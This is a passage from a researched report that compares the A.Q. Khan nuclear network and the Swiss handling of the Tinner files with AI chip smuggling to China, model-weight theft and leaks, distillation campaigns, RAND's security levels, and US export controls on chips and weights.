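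The early commercial effects seem large. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared. It also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That would be around a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. If that is roughly right, Chinese developers already have a lot of computing power that a rule on foreign data centres cannot restrict.

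Enforcing the limit on renting will also require a different kind of inspection. Officials can check for smuggled servers by counting the servers in a warehouse, but to find out who is using a rented chip, they need contracts, payment records and network logs. The customer named in those records may be another front company like Palm Harbour, renting for someone else.

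## The network's drawings as computer files

By the end of 2000 Khan's network had begun scanning its drawings into computer files. The paper copies had been cumbersome for Khan's staff in Dubai and for Johan Meyer in South Africa, who had an 18-inch stack. With the files, the network could supply any number of workshops and customers from one set, and investigators who later seized a set could not tell how many others there were. A Chinese developer who rents chips in Malaysia can similarly bring the finished model home as a file.

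### Scanning for Khan

Urs Tinner, the Swiss consultant who set up SCOPE's machines, did some of the scanning. According to the Swiss Federal Criminal Court's judgment in the Tinner family's case, *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (Bundesstrafgericht, 2012), Tahir told investigators that Tinner had digitised centrifuge drawings for Khan and that the Libyans received one set of the files. Tahir's statement was not formal testimony, but Tinner himself admitted the scanning. He told German investigators that the documents had shown him exactly what the customer wanted to build. In Switzerland he was vaguer and said nobody had explained them to him. He also said he had copied some and asked his father what he thought of them, but got no answer.

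At SCOPE, Tinner took back his paper drawings and deleted the copies from the factory's computers. He evidently understood that anyone who scanned a drawing would have a copy until they deleted it.

From November 2004, Swiss investigators searched the family's homes and many companies. They found a diagram on Marco Tinner's computer of a plant in which 5,832 linked centrifuges would enrich uranium to 90 per cent. His father Friedrich had digitised the diagram in December 2000. South African prosecutors gave the same number of centrifuges for the plant that Meyer's pipework was meant for, so the suppliers in the two countries were probably working from copies of the same plan.

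Other files from Marco's home dealt with testing centrifuges and controlling the flow of gas through them. Some named their author as "garf", apparently short for the code name Garfield. Marco denied writing them and said he was not the only person who had used that name.

Albright (2008) reports in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* that the whole collection of computer files came to over 1,000 megabytes, small enough to fit on two or three CDs, and that encryption made the files difficult to read.

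### The smaller weapon design

In 2006 IAEA experts, whom Swiss prosecutors had asked for help, identified nuclear weapon designs among the seized material. The Swiss justice minister heard about the designs that July from the American attorney general, according to the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), the annual report of the Swiss parliament's oversight committees.

The public learned more in June 2008, when Albright published his account. The design Libya had received on paper was for a Chinese warhead tested in 1966, which was too large for Libya's missiles. Albright wrote that the Swiss files included designs for smaller, more sophisticated weapons. These designs would have suited Iran and North Korea, which were struggling to make a warhead small enough for their missiles.

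Albright believed the designs came from Pakistan's own arsenal. He reported that a senior IAEA official had told the Pakistani government about them, and that the Pakistanis were shocked because they realised the designs had to be theirs. Publicly, Pakistan's Foreign Ministry insisted that "no foreigner has any access to Pakistan's nuclear designs" (Crail, *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*). Albright's account of the private reaction is second-hand and does not name the official, but the ministry would have had good reason to deny the loss even if it had happened.

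The IAEA's September 2008 report on Libya supports part of his account. The IAEA found that network members had substantial information about making a nuclear weapon, some of it on computers. Their documents on making uranium weapon parts and testing components were more up to date than a related document found in Iran. The report does not mention a compact warhead or say whose design the network had.

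The report warns that much of the network's sensitive information existed in electronic form, "enabling easier use and dissemination". Such a general warning is unusual in a report on one country's compliance. The agency was worried about the centrifuge files and found the weapon files "more disturbing". Its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, later repeated the concern, according to World Nuclear News' *Non-proliferation dominates as IAEA looks to the future*.

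The weapon files may not have been complete. In July 2009 an IAEA expert who had examined the pages still in Swiss hands told a member of parliament that they did not contain all the knowledge needed to build a weapon. But most of the original material was gone by then.

### Why Switzerland destroyed its evidence

On 14 November 2007 the Swiss cabinet ordered officials to destroy everything investigators had seized from the Tinners. Two days earlier the justice minister had called possession of the files a serious problem for the country. He said the United States was pressing Switzerland to hand over the data or destroy the sensitive information completely. His ministry thought destroying the evidence would probably end the criminal case, but argued that the danger of the files, Switzerland's treaty obligations and its foreign relations mattered more. The cabinet agreed and acted under its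 emergency powers.

President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction of the documents on 23 May 2008. He said they covered weapon designs, centrifuges and guided missiles, and that the government wanted to keep them from reaching a terrorist organisation. According to the Federal Criminal Court, officials destroyed the last of the material two weeks after his announcement.

The parliamentary delegation that oversees the Swiss intelligence services found the decision to destroy the evidence disproportionate (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, *Fall Tinner*, 2009). It noted that the cabinet first considered the risk from the weapon designs 16 months after the justice ministry learned of them. There was no specific threat at that point, and officials could still have improved security. They destroyed the rest of the evidence along with the weapon designs because nobody had separated the two in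 time.

The delegation also found that the United States had suggested a milder solution, in which a country entitled to possess nuclear weapons would take the designs and give Swiss prosecutors continued access to them. The cabinet never considered this proposal. American pressure therefore helps explain why Switzerland wanted to get rid of the weapon designs, but not why it destroyed the rest of the evidence.

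Some people suspected that the destruction was really meant to hide the Tinners' work for the CIA. A diplomat told Crail that if the Swiss could protect billions in numbered bank accounts, "they can guard a few CDs". The suspicion is reasonable, because three months before the order the cabinet had refused to allow prosecutions over the family's work for a foreign intelligence service. But the American proposal would have left the evidence about the CIA in Switzerland, so it is hard to say that Washington insisted on destroying it. The Swiss government may have had its own reasons for avoiding a trial about foreign spies.

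The United States may also have kept a copy of the files. Albright thought it had probably received at least part of them before the Swiss destroyed them, but he had no confirmation.

### A forgotten set of binders

On 16 December 2008, months after the destruction had finished, the prosecutor in charge of the case found 39 binders of the Tinner documents, including some of the weapon designs, in his office's archive.

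The Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen describe how the binders got there. In the spring of 2006, before handing over their final report, the federal police copied it and its supporting documents for their own use. They offered a set to the prosecutors' office, where administrative staff accepted without telling the prosecutor because it would save some photocopying. The staff put the binders in a locked archive for lack of space and forgot them. When officials collected the Tinner files from across the government in the last weeks of 2007, nobody checked systematically who had copied what.

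They also missed copies that had reached two federal courts during earlier appeals. In April 2009 the Federal Criminal Court wrote to the justice ministry to ask whether its copies needed special security. The court received no reply, and the ministry later said the letter had never arrived.

The cabinet at first hoped that the IAEA would take the most sensitive papers, but the agency declined. In June 2009 it advised that a country without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, possess documents about them. But it accepted that the purpose mattered, and an IAEA expert later confirmed that Switzerland could use the designs in a prosecution if their contents stayed secret. Once the case was over, destroying them would be safest. The agency added that no treaty barred Switzerland from having documents on uranium enrichment.

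On 24 June 2009 the cabinet decided to destroy the weapon designs anyway and to replace them with sheets describing what each page had contained. The designs ran to 103 pages, or 58 without duplicates. The same day, the Federal Criminal Court demanded that the government keep the originals until the case ended, because descriptions might not be enough for a fair trial. The parliamentary delegation argued that a sovereign state should be able to keep fewer than a hundred pages safe. It also thought the cabinet was absurd to deny the investigating judge custody of enrichment papers that any private person in Switzerland could legally own.

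In July the court authorised the judge to take the documents by force if necessary. He and officers from the canton of Bern went to the federal police's offices and seized a safe that he thought held the keys to the files, but he did not get the files.

The two sides eventually reached a partial compromise. The judge could read the enrichment papers but not take them away, and the cabinet postponed destroying the weapon designs but still would not release them. In March 2013, after the judgments became final, the justice ministry destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision. At the IAEA's request, it gave the agency a few of the enrichment documents, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

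### What the court could no longer find out

The rediscovered binders helped the prosecution continue, but they held paper copies of only part of the evidence. The seized storage devices were gone, as were the exact copies investigators had made of other devices. Without them, experts could no longer check when someone had created a file or copied it to another device. This information might have helped show where else the drawings had gone.

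The judges called the destruction hard to understand. They could not determine whether the Tinners had helped to expose Libya's programme or sabotage its equipment. For the same reason, prosecutors gave the family the benefit of the doubt about its actions after 18 June 2003 and brought no charges for them.

With the prosecution's case weakened, the judges accepted the plea bargain, although they thought the sons' penalties should have been about a fifth heavier and the father's up to a third heavier.

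Khan also tried to benefit from the destruction of the documents. He told a Japanese news agency in May 2008 that they would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence. The other evidence against him makes this doubtful, but nobody can now check the documents to refute him.

### Who else had copies

Tahir's statement is direct evidence that one customer, Libya, received digital centrifuge drawings. The evidence about the compact weapon design is much weaker. Crail mentions reports that investigators also found it on computers linked to the network in Bangkok and "several other cities around the world", but he does not say who owned the computers. If the reports are right, destroying the Swiss files could not have removed the design from circulation.

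No public evidence shows that Iran, North Korea or anyone else bought the digital weapon design. Albright asked why the Tinners would have had it unless they had sold it for Khan or meant to. The family might instead have kept it from a scanning job, perhaps to bargain with, since Urs Tinner scanned documents for Khan and admitted making copies. But the network had already given Libya one weapon design, and copies of the second in several cities would be easier to explain if Khan had planned to offer it to customers.

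The senior IAEA official quoted by Albright doubted that only the Tinners had the designs, and called it "a very scary possibility" that others had them too. The official asked how the authorities could recover the files if they did not know who had them. Gulf News' *Report on Libya details robust nuclear trade* noted that the network might also have had unidentified customers, given the gaps in the IAEA's knowledge of it.

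In Libya, by contrast, inspectors could compare the equipment they found with shipping papers, payment records and what the suppliers told them. British and American teams then removed the centrifuges and parts, so Libya could no longer use them. By September 2008 the IAEA considered the issues it had raised about Libya's programme no longer outstanding, although it could not reconstruct every detail.

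The agency could not settle the question of the files in the same way. An inspector with a good inventory could have noticed a centrifuge missing from a Libyan warehouse, but copying a drawing would have left the original in place and the inventory correct. Inspectors could seal Libya's weapon documents and watch Swiss officials destroy the last binders they knew about, but they could not certify that no other copies existed. The Swiss government had failed to find all the copies even in its own offices, where it could have questioned the staff and searched every room.

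## How model weights are stolen, leaked, imitated and given away

Anyone searching for stray copies of a model's weights would have much the same trouble as the Swiss officials who searched for the Tinner files. Weights spread when somebody steals them, when an authorised holder leaks them, or when the developer publishes them for anyone to download. A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying its weights. In distillation, a competitor asks the model questions and trains its own model on the answers.

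A defence against one of these is often useless against another. Better locks on a data centre don't stop a paying customer from collecting a model's answers, and a dishonest employee can steal the weights even if the company watches its customers.

### No publicly confirmed theft

As of early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. The nearest known cases involved stolen trade secrets and unauthorised access to a model, both of them allegations. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Those secrets concerned the chips and software in Google's data centres rather than a finished model. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of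 the Claude models, was investigating a claim of unauthorised access to its Mythos model, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. An intruder of this kind can use the model until the company blocks access, but does not have a copy of it.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed about 30 specialists for its report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Many of those who worked in national security said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief could also run a stolen model privately, where the developer could not recognise it.

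Weights attract thieves because whoever steals them gets the results of all the developer's spending on computing, data and research without paying for it. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

Know-how may be worth stealing too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A developer that stole 16 months' worth of such progress could reach the same level with a quarter of the computing power. For a company short of chips, that could be more useful than one stolen model, which newer models will soon overtake. Know-how is also harder to protect. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but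 its methods are in code, documents and what its staff remember, and some of them can leak in a conversation.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report lists 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker each level should be able to stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers and untargeted mass attacks |
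| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Individual hackers, or capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known hacker groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in standard operations | Intelligence agencies able to mount over 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in top-priority operations | The handful of operations that such a state puts first |

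Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, in case one fails: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

Khan would have been an insider in this scheme, and RAND does not expect a company to stop insiders until it reaches SL3. His employers at FDO left him alone with secret centrifuge documents for 16 days. A company at SL3 would give few people access to the weights, monitor what they did, and make them work through software that reduces the risk of copying. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

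SL4 and SL5 differ largely in how much priority the attacker gives the operation, because the same intelligence agency could be behind either kind of attack. A laboratory could therefore become less secure without changing anything, because its models had become valuable enough for a foreign government to give stealing them a higher priority.

Repeated attempts also favour the attacker. If each operation had a 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent operations succeeded would be about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95²⁰). One success is enough, since the developer cannot get the copy back.

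In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It thought that no company using standard products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that the measures required would probably need help from national security agencies. SL5 would keep weights on a completely isolated network except when the model was serving users, but a commercial model has to serve users all the time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first attempt to set out detailed requirements for data centres to meet SL5.

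The upper levels are also less certain than the scale implies. RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 required, but they disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. The experts are well informed, but most such attacks remain secret, so outsiders have little evidence for checking their judgements.

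### Where the laboratories place themselves

Leading laboratories reveal little about which level they have reached. Lisa Thiergart, who works on AI security, said in her talk *Security* that this was "not publicly stated anywhere" and offered her own estimate. Companies have good reason to keep quiet, since a list of missing defences would help an attacker, but as a result governments and customers cannot tell a well-defended laboratory from a poorly defended one.

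Anthropic has published more about its aims than about its results. In September 2023 it released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the safeguards for a model to the dangers it poses. A past version of the policy included a security standard called ASL-3, under which Anthropic would check whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". This standard is roughly equivalent to RAND's SL3, since state agencies appear only at the two levels above SL3.

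Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It has since changed its approach. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the British research centre GovAI, the company now argues that some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. The safeguards it has made conditional in this way include a RAND security level. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz identifies that level as SL4 and adds that Anthropic's own security must now cover insiders.

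Anthropic therefore seems to think the whole industry should reach SL4, without claiming to have reached it itself. Mowshowitz objects that a company should try very hard to do at least what it recommends for everyone. Anthropic's argument has some force, because one secure laboratory does not help much if a thief can get an equally capable model from a competitor. But if each company waits for the others, none may ever spend the money.

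### The LLaMA leak

The best-known leak is that of LLaMA, a language model Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. RAND describes this as an irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time.

Meta's application process had the same weakness as an end-user statement in export control. It could establish who would receive the model, but it could not stop a genuine recipient from passing it on. Unlike the buyers of diverted centrifuge parts or chips, the recipient could also keep the model after passing it on.

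RAND counts "arguably two" such leaks. The doubtful one is from January 2024, when the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that a model circulating online was his company's and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the weights seem to have leaked through someone outside the company that trained the model, so stronger defences at that company's data centre would not have helped.

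The damage from the LLaMA leak was limited because Meta released the weights of a better successor, Llama 2, a few months later, in July 2023, and allowed most commercial uses. A company whose business depends on keeping its weights private would have had much more to lose.

### How distillation works

Developers often use distillation on their own models to make a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one on chosen tasks. The larger model, the "teacher", answers many questions. The developers discard the poor answers and train the smaller model, the "student", on the rest.

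They can do the same with another company's model if they have access to its answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report from 17 November, gives an example from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. In 2024, researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to improve Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, without ever having o1's weights.

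According to Reuters, distillation can transfer selected skills to a model that costs less to run, but it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing. A former Alibaba engineer said it appeals to companies with few chips because they pay for a difficult answer once and can use it in training repeatedly. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that developers who relied too heavily on distillation would come to depend on other people's breakthroughs.

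### The American accusations

American complaints about Chinese distillation go back at least to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly connected to the Chinese company DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's service, according to Just Security. OpenAI and Anthropic made their own accusations in early 2026, and in April the White House accused China of running "industrial-scale" campaigns.

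On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, published the most detailed accusation so far, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of words, from American models in millions of exchanges. That is at least a hundred times as many exchanges as there were examples in the Shanghai project. The agencies also concluded that distillation was the core of the companies' development work.

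The agencies accept that distillation is "a legitimate and useful technique", but object to its scale and to how the companies got access. Chinese developers allegedly bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid the customers' identity and let them get around American companies' regional restrictions. Front companies in transit ports hide the buyers of smuggled goods in a similar way. The agencies advised American companies to look for suspicious patterns of use, share information with one another, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. Altering the answers could make them less useful for distillation, but it could also give honest customers worse answers if a company wrongly suspected them.

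Parts of the advisory are careless. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models. Yet the American models on their list include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. R1 had appeared early in the year. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or combined several campaigns, but the dates they give cannot be right. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published, so Moonshot could have run it on its own machines without using OpenAI's service. The broader accusation still fits what American companies had reported, but these mistakes are a reason not to rely on the details.

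China rejected the accusation the next day, Associated Press (2026) reported. Its embassy in Washington had denied similar claims earlier in the year and said Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, according to TechRadar. When American officials raised distillation in private talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard technique. They were willing to act against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, a US official told Reuters.

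Both sides have a point. Distillation is common outside China and not illegal in itself. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, and someone who hides behind a reseller presumably knows that the company would refuse to serve them directly. Breaking those terms is a breach of contract. It is less clear whether a particular campaign is also theft of intellectual property, and American officials in Chengdu claimed only that some campaigns could be.

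The Chinese government's role is also uncertain. The agencies wrote that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered the campaigns. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but the government documents contain no instruction to companies to distil American models.

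The Chinese companies' gains are also hard to measure. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Measuring the gain would require knowing how a model would have performed without the American answers, and only its developer could test that. The technical limits Reuters describes make the second view more plausible, since a company still needs chips and skilled engineers to turn the answers into a good model. Even so, distillation weakens the American chip controls, because it lets Chinese developers benefit from computing that American companies have already paid for.

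### Kimi K3 and open release

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which means it lets anyone download the weights. RAND's security levels do not apply to such a model, because there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can get elsewhere.

The American agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to train Kimi K3. If that is right, Moonshot acquired some of Fable 5's abilities by distillation, against Anthropic's wishes, and then gave them away to everyone. Anthropic could block the accounts Moonshot was using, but it could do nothing about the copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

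Some of the beneficiaries may be American. In the month Kimi K3 was released, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that prominent US developers were building products on Chinese open models. The Chinese companies had offered those models for others to use, whereas Anthropic had not offered Claude's answers as training material. A product built on Kimi K3 could still contain skills that Moonshot had extracted from Claude.

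Open release lets independent researchers examine the model, and a business can run it on its own computers without worrying that a foreign supplier will cut it off. But the developer can no longer see who is using the model, refuse a dangerous customer, or withdraw it if somebody discovers a serious problem. RAND advises deciding model by model whether the risks justify controlling access. It admits that methods for judging those risks are still at an early stage, and a developer who wrongly decides to release a model cannot reverse the decision.

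### American export rules on weights

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule controlling the export of model weights. It covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. An H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months at full speed to reach that threshold. Developers would have needed a licence to send these weights to most countries, with exceptions for companies based in the United States or close allies.

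The administration exempted open weights from its export rule. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, because a buyer who was refused one could download the open model instead. Each open release more powerful than the previous best, even one from a Chinese company, would therefore have reduced the range of models the American rule controlled.

The control never had much practical effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the whole rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued the rule would hold back American innovation and burden companies. The control on weights stayed in the regulations until the Bureau of Industry and Security removed it in its rule of 19 November 2026.

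The United States currently has no export licence requirement specifically for AI model weights. More general export rules can still cover closed weights, for example if the recipient is on the Entity List or the exporter knows that the weights will support a weapons programme. Published weights generally fall outside the export regulations altogether.

The withdrawal makes little difference to theft, because thieves would not have applied for a licence and theft is still a crime under trade secret and computer intrusion laws. The control also did not cover distillation, in which no weights cross a border. The control would have mattered more for leaks, because a company that wanted to give its weights to a foreign customer or store them in a foreign data centre would often have needed a licence first, and officials could have required proper security there.

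American rules are now stricter about chips than about the models trained on them. An exporter needs a licence to supply a foreign data centre that it knows rents large numbers of chips to Chinese companies. An American developer can generally send a finished model to a Chinese company without a licence, as long as the company isn't on a restricted list and the developer doesn't know of any forbidden use.

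## What chip smuggling shares with the Khan network, and where it differs

People who smuggle AI chips into China use many of the methods that Khan's network used to supply Iran and Libya. The table compares the main ones. Several of the chip examples are allegations that no court has yet tested.

| Feature | Khan network | AI chip smuggling |
|---|---|---|
| Front companies | Trading firms in Dubai received parts meant for Libya | Hao Global, a shell company near Houston, exported chips illegally |
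| Transit countries | Goods made in Malaysia, Turkey and elsewhere passed through Dubai | Servers pass through Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand |
| False labels | The BBC China's manifest listed "used machine parts" | Smugglers declared chips as adapters and contactor controllers |
| Brokers working for profit | B.S.A. Tahir organised Libya's order | Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case |
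| What suppliers knew | Johan Meyer knew he was building enrichment equipment, while SCOPE's staff thought they were making oil and gas parts | Prosecutors allege that a Super Micro co-founder took part and that the company's compliance staff were deceived |
| Gaps in local law | Pakistan had no export control law under which to charge Khan | China does not forbid the resale of smuggled chips |
| Slow official action | Britain and the United States knew of Libya's order in 2000 and seized a shipment in 2003 | The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and restricted it in November 2026 |

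Most of these similarities come from how export licensing works. If officials judge an order by its declared buyer, smugglers will invent a buyer, and if a rule covers only some countries, they will ship through others. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that American technology was reaching China illegally long before AI chips, that the smugglers were rarely penalized, and that some chip sellers relabel their shipments as tea or toys. The same table could probably describe the smuggling of aircraft parts, so the similarities are weak evidence that chip smuggling will turn out as the Khan affair did, though they are good evidence that officials need better ways to check buyers.

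Khan's network and chip smugglers have both used Malaysia, but for different purposes. Khan's network used it as a manufacturing site and Dubai as the transit point. Chip smugglers use Malaysia as a transit point. Because the country also has a large data-centre industry that imports servers for its own use, officials there have more trouble telling a suspicious delivery from an ordinary one.

Smugglers can also change the countries they ship through. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* reports that chips often pass through several jurisdictions, typically ones that American restrictions do not cover. C4ADS (2026), a research group in Washington, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Of those three transit countries, only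 Malaysia is among the five that have needed licences since November 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) says that the American government did not publish its evidence for choosing those five.

The slow official response is a more telling similarity, because in both cases the United States had competing goals. It needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan while Khan was buying and selling, and in 2026 the administration held back more than 100 names from the Entity List while it tried to avoid a confrontation with Beijing.

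### Few makers, many buyers

Khan's network could replace a supplier. When Tahir gave up his plan to have centrifuge parts made in Turkey, he had them made in Malaysia instead. Chip smugglers can't switch manufacturers this way, because Nvidia designs every H200 and only a handful of factories make them. Each chip also has a serial number, so Nvidia could in principle track every one from the factory.

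In practice, Nvidia quickly loses track of its chips because it sells mostly through server makers and distributors. Jensen Huang told the Senate that chips had reached China "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). A serial number that is only on a sticker is also of limited use. In the Super Micro case, the brokers allegedly moved the stickers onto dummy servers.

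The buyers differ even more than the makers. Khan's known customers were three governments with secret programmes. Chip smuggling better fits the phrase "Wal-Mart of private-sector proliferation", which Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, used for Khan's network, according to RUSI. In 2024 more than 70 distributors in China were openly advertising Nvidia chips, and some sold whole servers for around $300,000, Semafor reported. One Chinese student earned $600 for carrying six chips through Singapore customs. At the other end of the market, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order of 2,400 H100s for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances. The order was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia staff, yet Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts the chips among those diverted.

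One well-chosen seizure could do more damage to Khan's business than to the chip trade. Libya depended on a single network, and the loss of five containers helped persuade it to open its programme to inspection. If the authorities seize one shipment of servers, other sellers can still supply the same customers. A partial delivery is also more useful to a chip buyer, because each server works once it is installed, while Libya's thousands of centrifuge parts were useless without rotors.

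### A trade that is partly legal

The United States licenses the sale of some AI chips to China, including the H200, whereas no government openly licensed exports to a secret bomb programme. Licensing affects how much smuggling there is, because a buyer who can get a good chip legally has less reason to pay a smuggler.

Events in 2025 give some evidence of this. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with earlier export rules, and it sold well in China. In April the US government began to require a licence for it. The *Financial Times* reported that smugglers then brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China before the US relented in July. Many of these were B200s, which are much more powerful than the H20. According to Epoch AI, demand for smuggled chips seems to have fallen when the restriction ended. But China then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear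 whether smuggling recovered.

Partial legality also makes it harder to get help from other countries. Resolution 1540 requires UN members to control exports of nuclear goods, but no UN resolution requires them to do the same for AI chips. Washington is asking officials in Malaysia or Vietnam to enforce an American policy that it has changed several times and that allows some of the same technology to be sold to China. Those officials may reasonably see the matter as a trade dispute.

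### The Chinese state's part

The Pakistani state directed its own nuclear purchasing in the 1970s. No equally clear evidence has emerged that the Chinese state directs the smuggling of AI chips.

The best evidence of state involvement comes from Chinese government records. C4ADS found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of these institutions had ties to the government and the defence industry. They bought the chips as part of much larger contracts, through companies without proper credentials. Fifty-six chips would fill only seven standard servers, but C4ADS counted only those the documents mentioned explicitly and is almost certain the real number is higher. The purchases show that publicly connected institutions use smuggled chips and do not hide it very carefully, but not that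 Beijing organised the smuggling. A university that bought from whoever had stock would leave the same records.

American officials have made stronger allegations with less public evidence. An FBI official said Greg Lui had sold servers to the Chinese government. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that US intelligence officials suspect Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, of having connections to Chinese intelligence. China denies this, and such connections would not show that Megaspeed bought its chips for the state.

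There is much better evidence that China tolerates the trade. Selling chips that the United States restricts is legal there, and CNAS researchers found 132 listings for them on three Chinese online marketplaces, many with photographs. The Chinese government controls the internet closely and could have such listings removed, but it has no obvious reason to, since the sellers are breaking only American law. Pakistan's leaders, by contrast, publicly denied that such exports took place while they let Khan carry on.

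China has also turned away American chips, first the H20 and later the H200. The government has left some 600,000 licensed H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, which suggests that it isn't trying to obtain as much American computing power as it can. It may want to protect Chinese chipmakers from legal competition while letting its AI developers find the best American chips for themselves. This would explain both the import restrictions and the open listings, though no public document sets out such a policy.

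Profit can explain most of what the smugglers do. The student who carried the six chips said, "I'm glad I was able to do something for my country", but he was also paid. On the present evidence, the Chinese state tolerates smuggling, and some institutions close to it are customers, but there is little evidence that the state directs the trade. Either way, Washington cannot expect Chinese police to stop the smuggling, so the controls have to stop the chips before they reach China.

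### How many chips have reached China

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from the cases that have come to light. The research group Epoch AI adds up the chips in public allegations, converting each type into "H100-equivalents" by comparing its speed on 8-bit numbers with that of an H100. Janford's 400 older A100s, for example, count as 126. The alleged total reached almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of the computing power that China had imported legally or produced itself.

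Two cases make up about nine-tenths of this total, and neither figure is a proven count of chips in China. The Super Micro case contributes about 141,000 H100-equivalents, which covers all $2.5 billion worth of servers that the Southeast Asian company bought, although prosecutors specify only $510 million worth that went to China. Megaspeed contributes another 111,000. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 processors, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000, which seem to be mostly Blackwell chips. But the missing chips could be in a warehouse, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Counting only the $510 million from Super Micro and excluding Megaspeed would bring the total below 60,000.

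Epoch AI's model accounts for the fact that the allegations could overstate or understate the amount of smuggling. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and it allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's did. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling becomes public, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gives a median estimate of about 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

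That guess matters more than anything else in the calculation. A quarter of 530,000 is about 130,000, so this is roughly what remains of the allegations after Epoch AI has discounted the doubtful ones. If only 10 per cent of smuggling came to light, the total would be

130,000 / 0.10 = 1.3 million,

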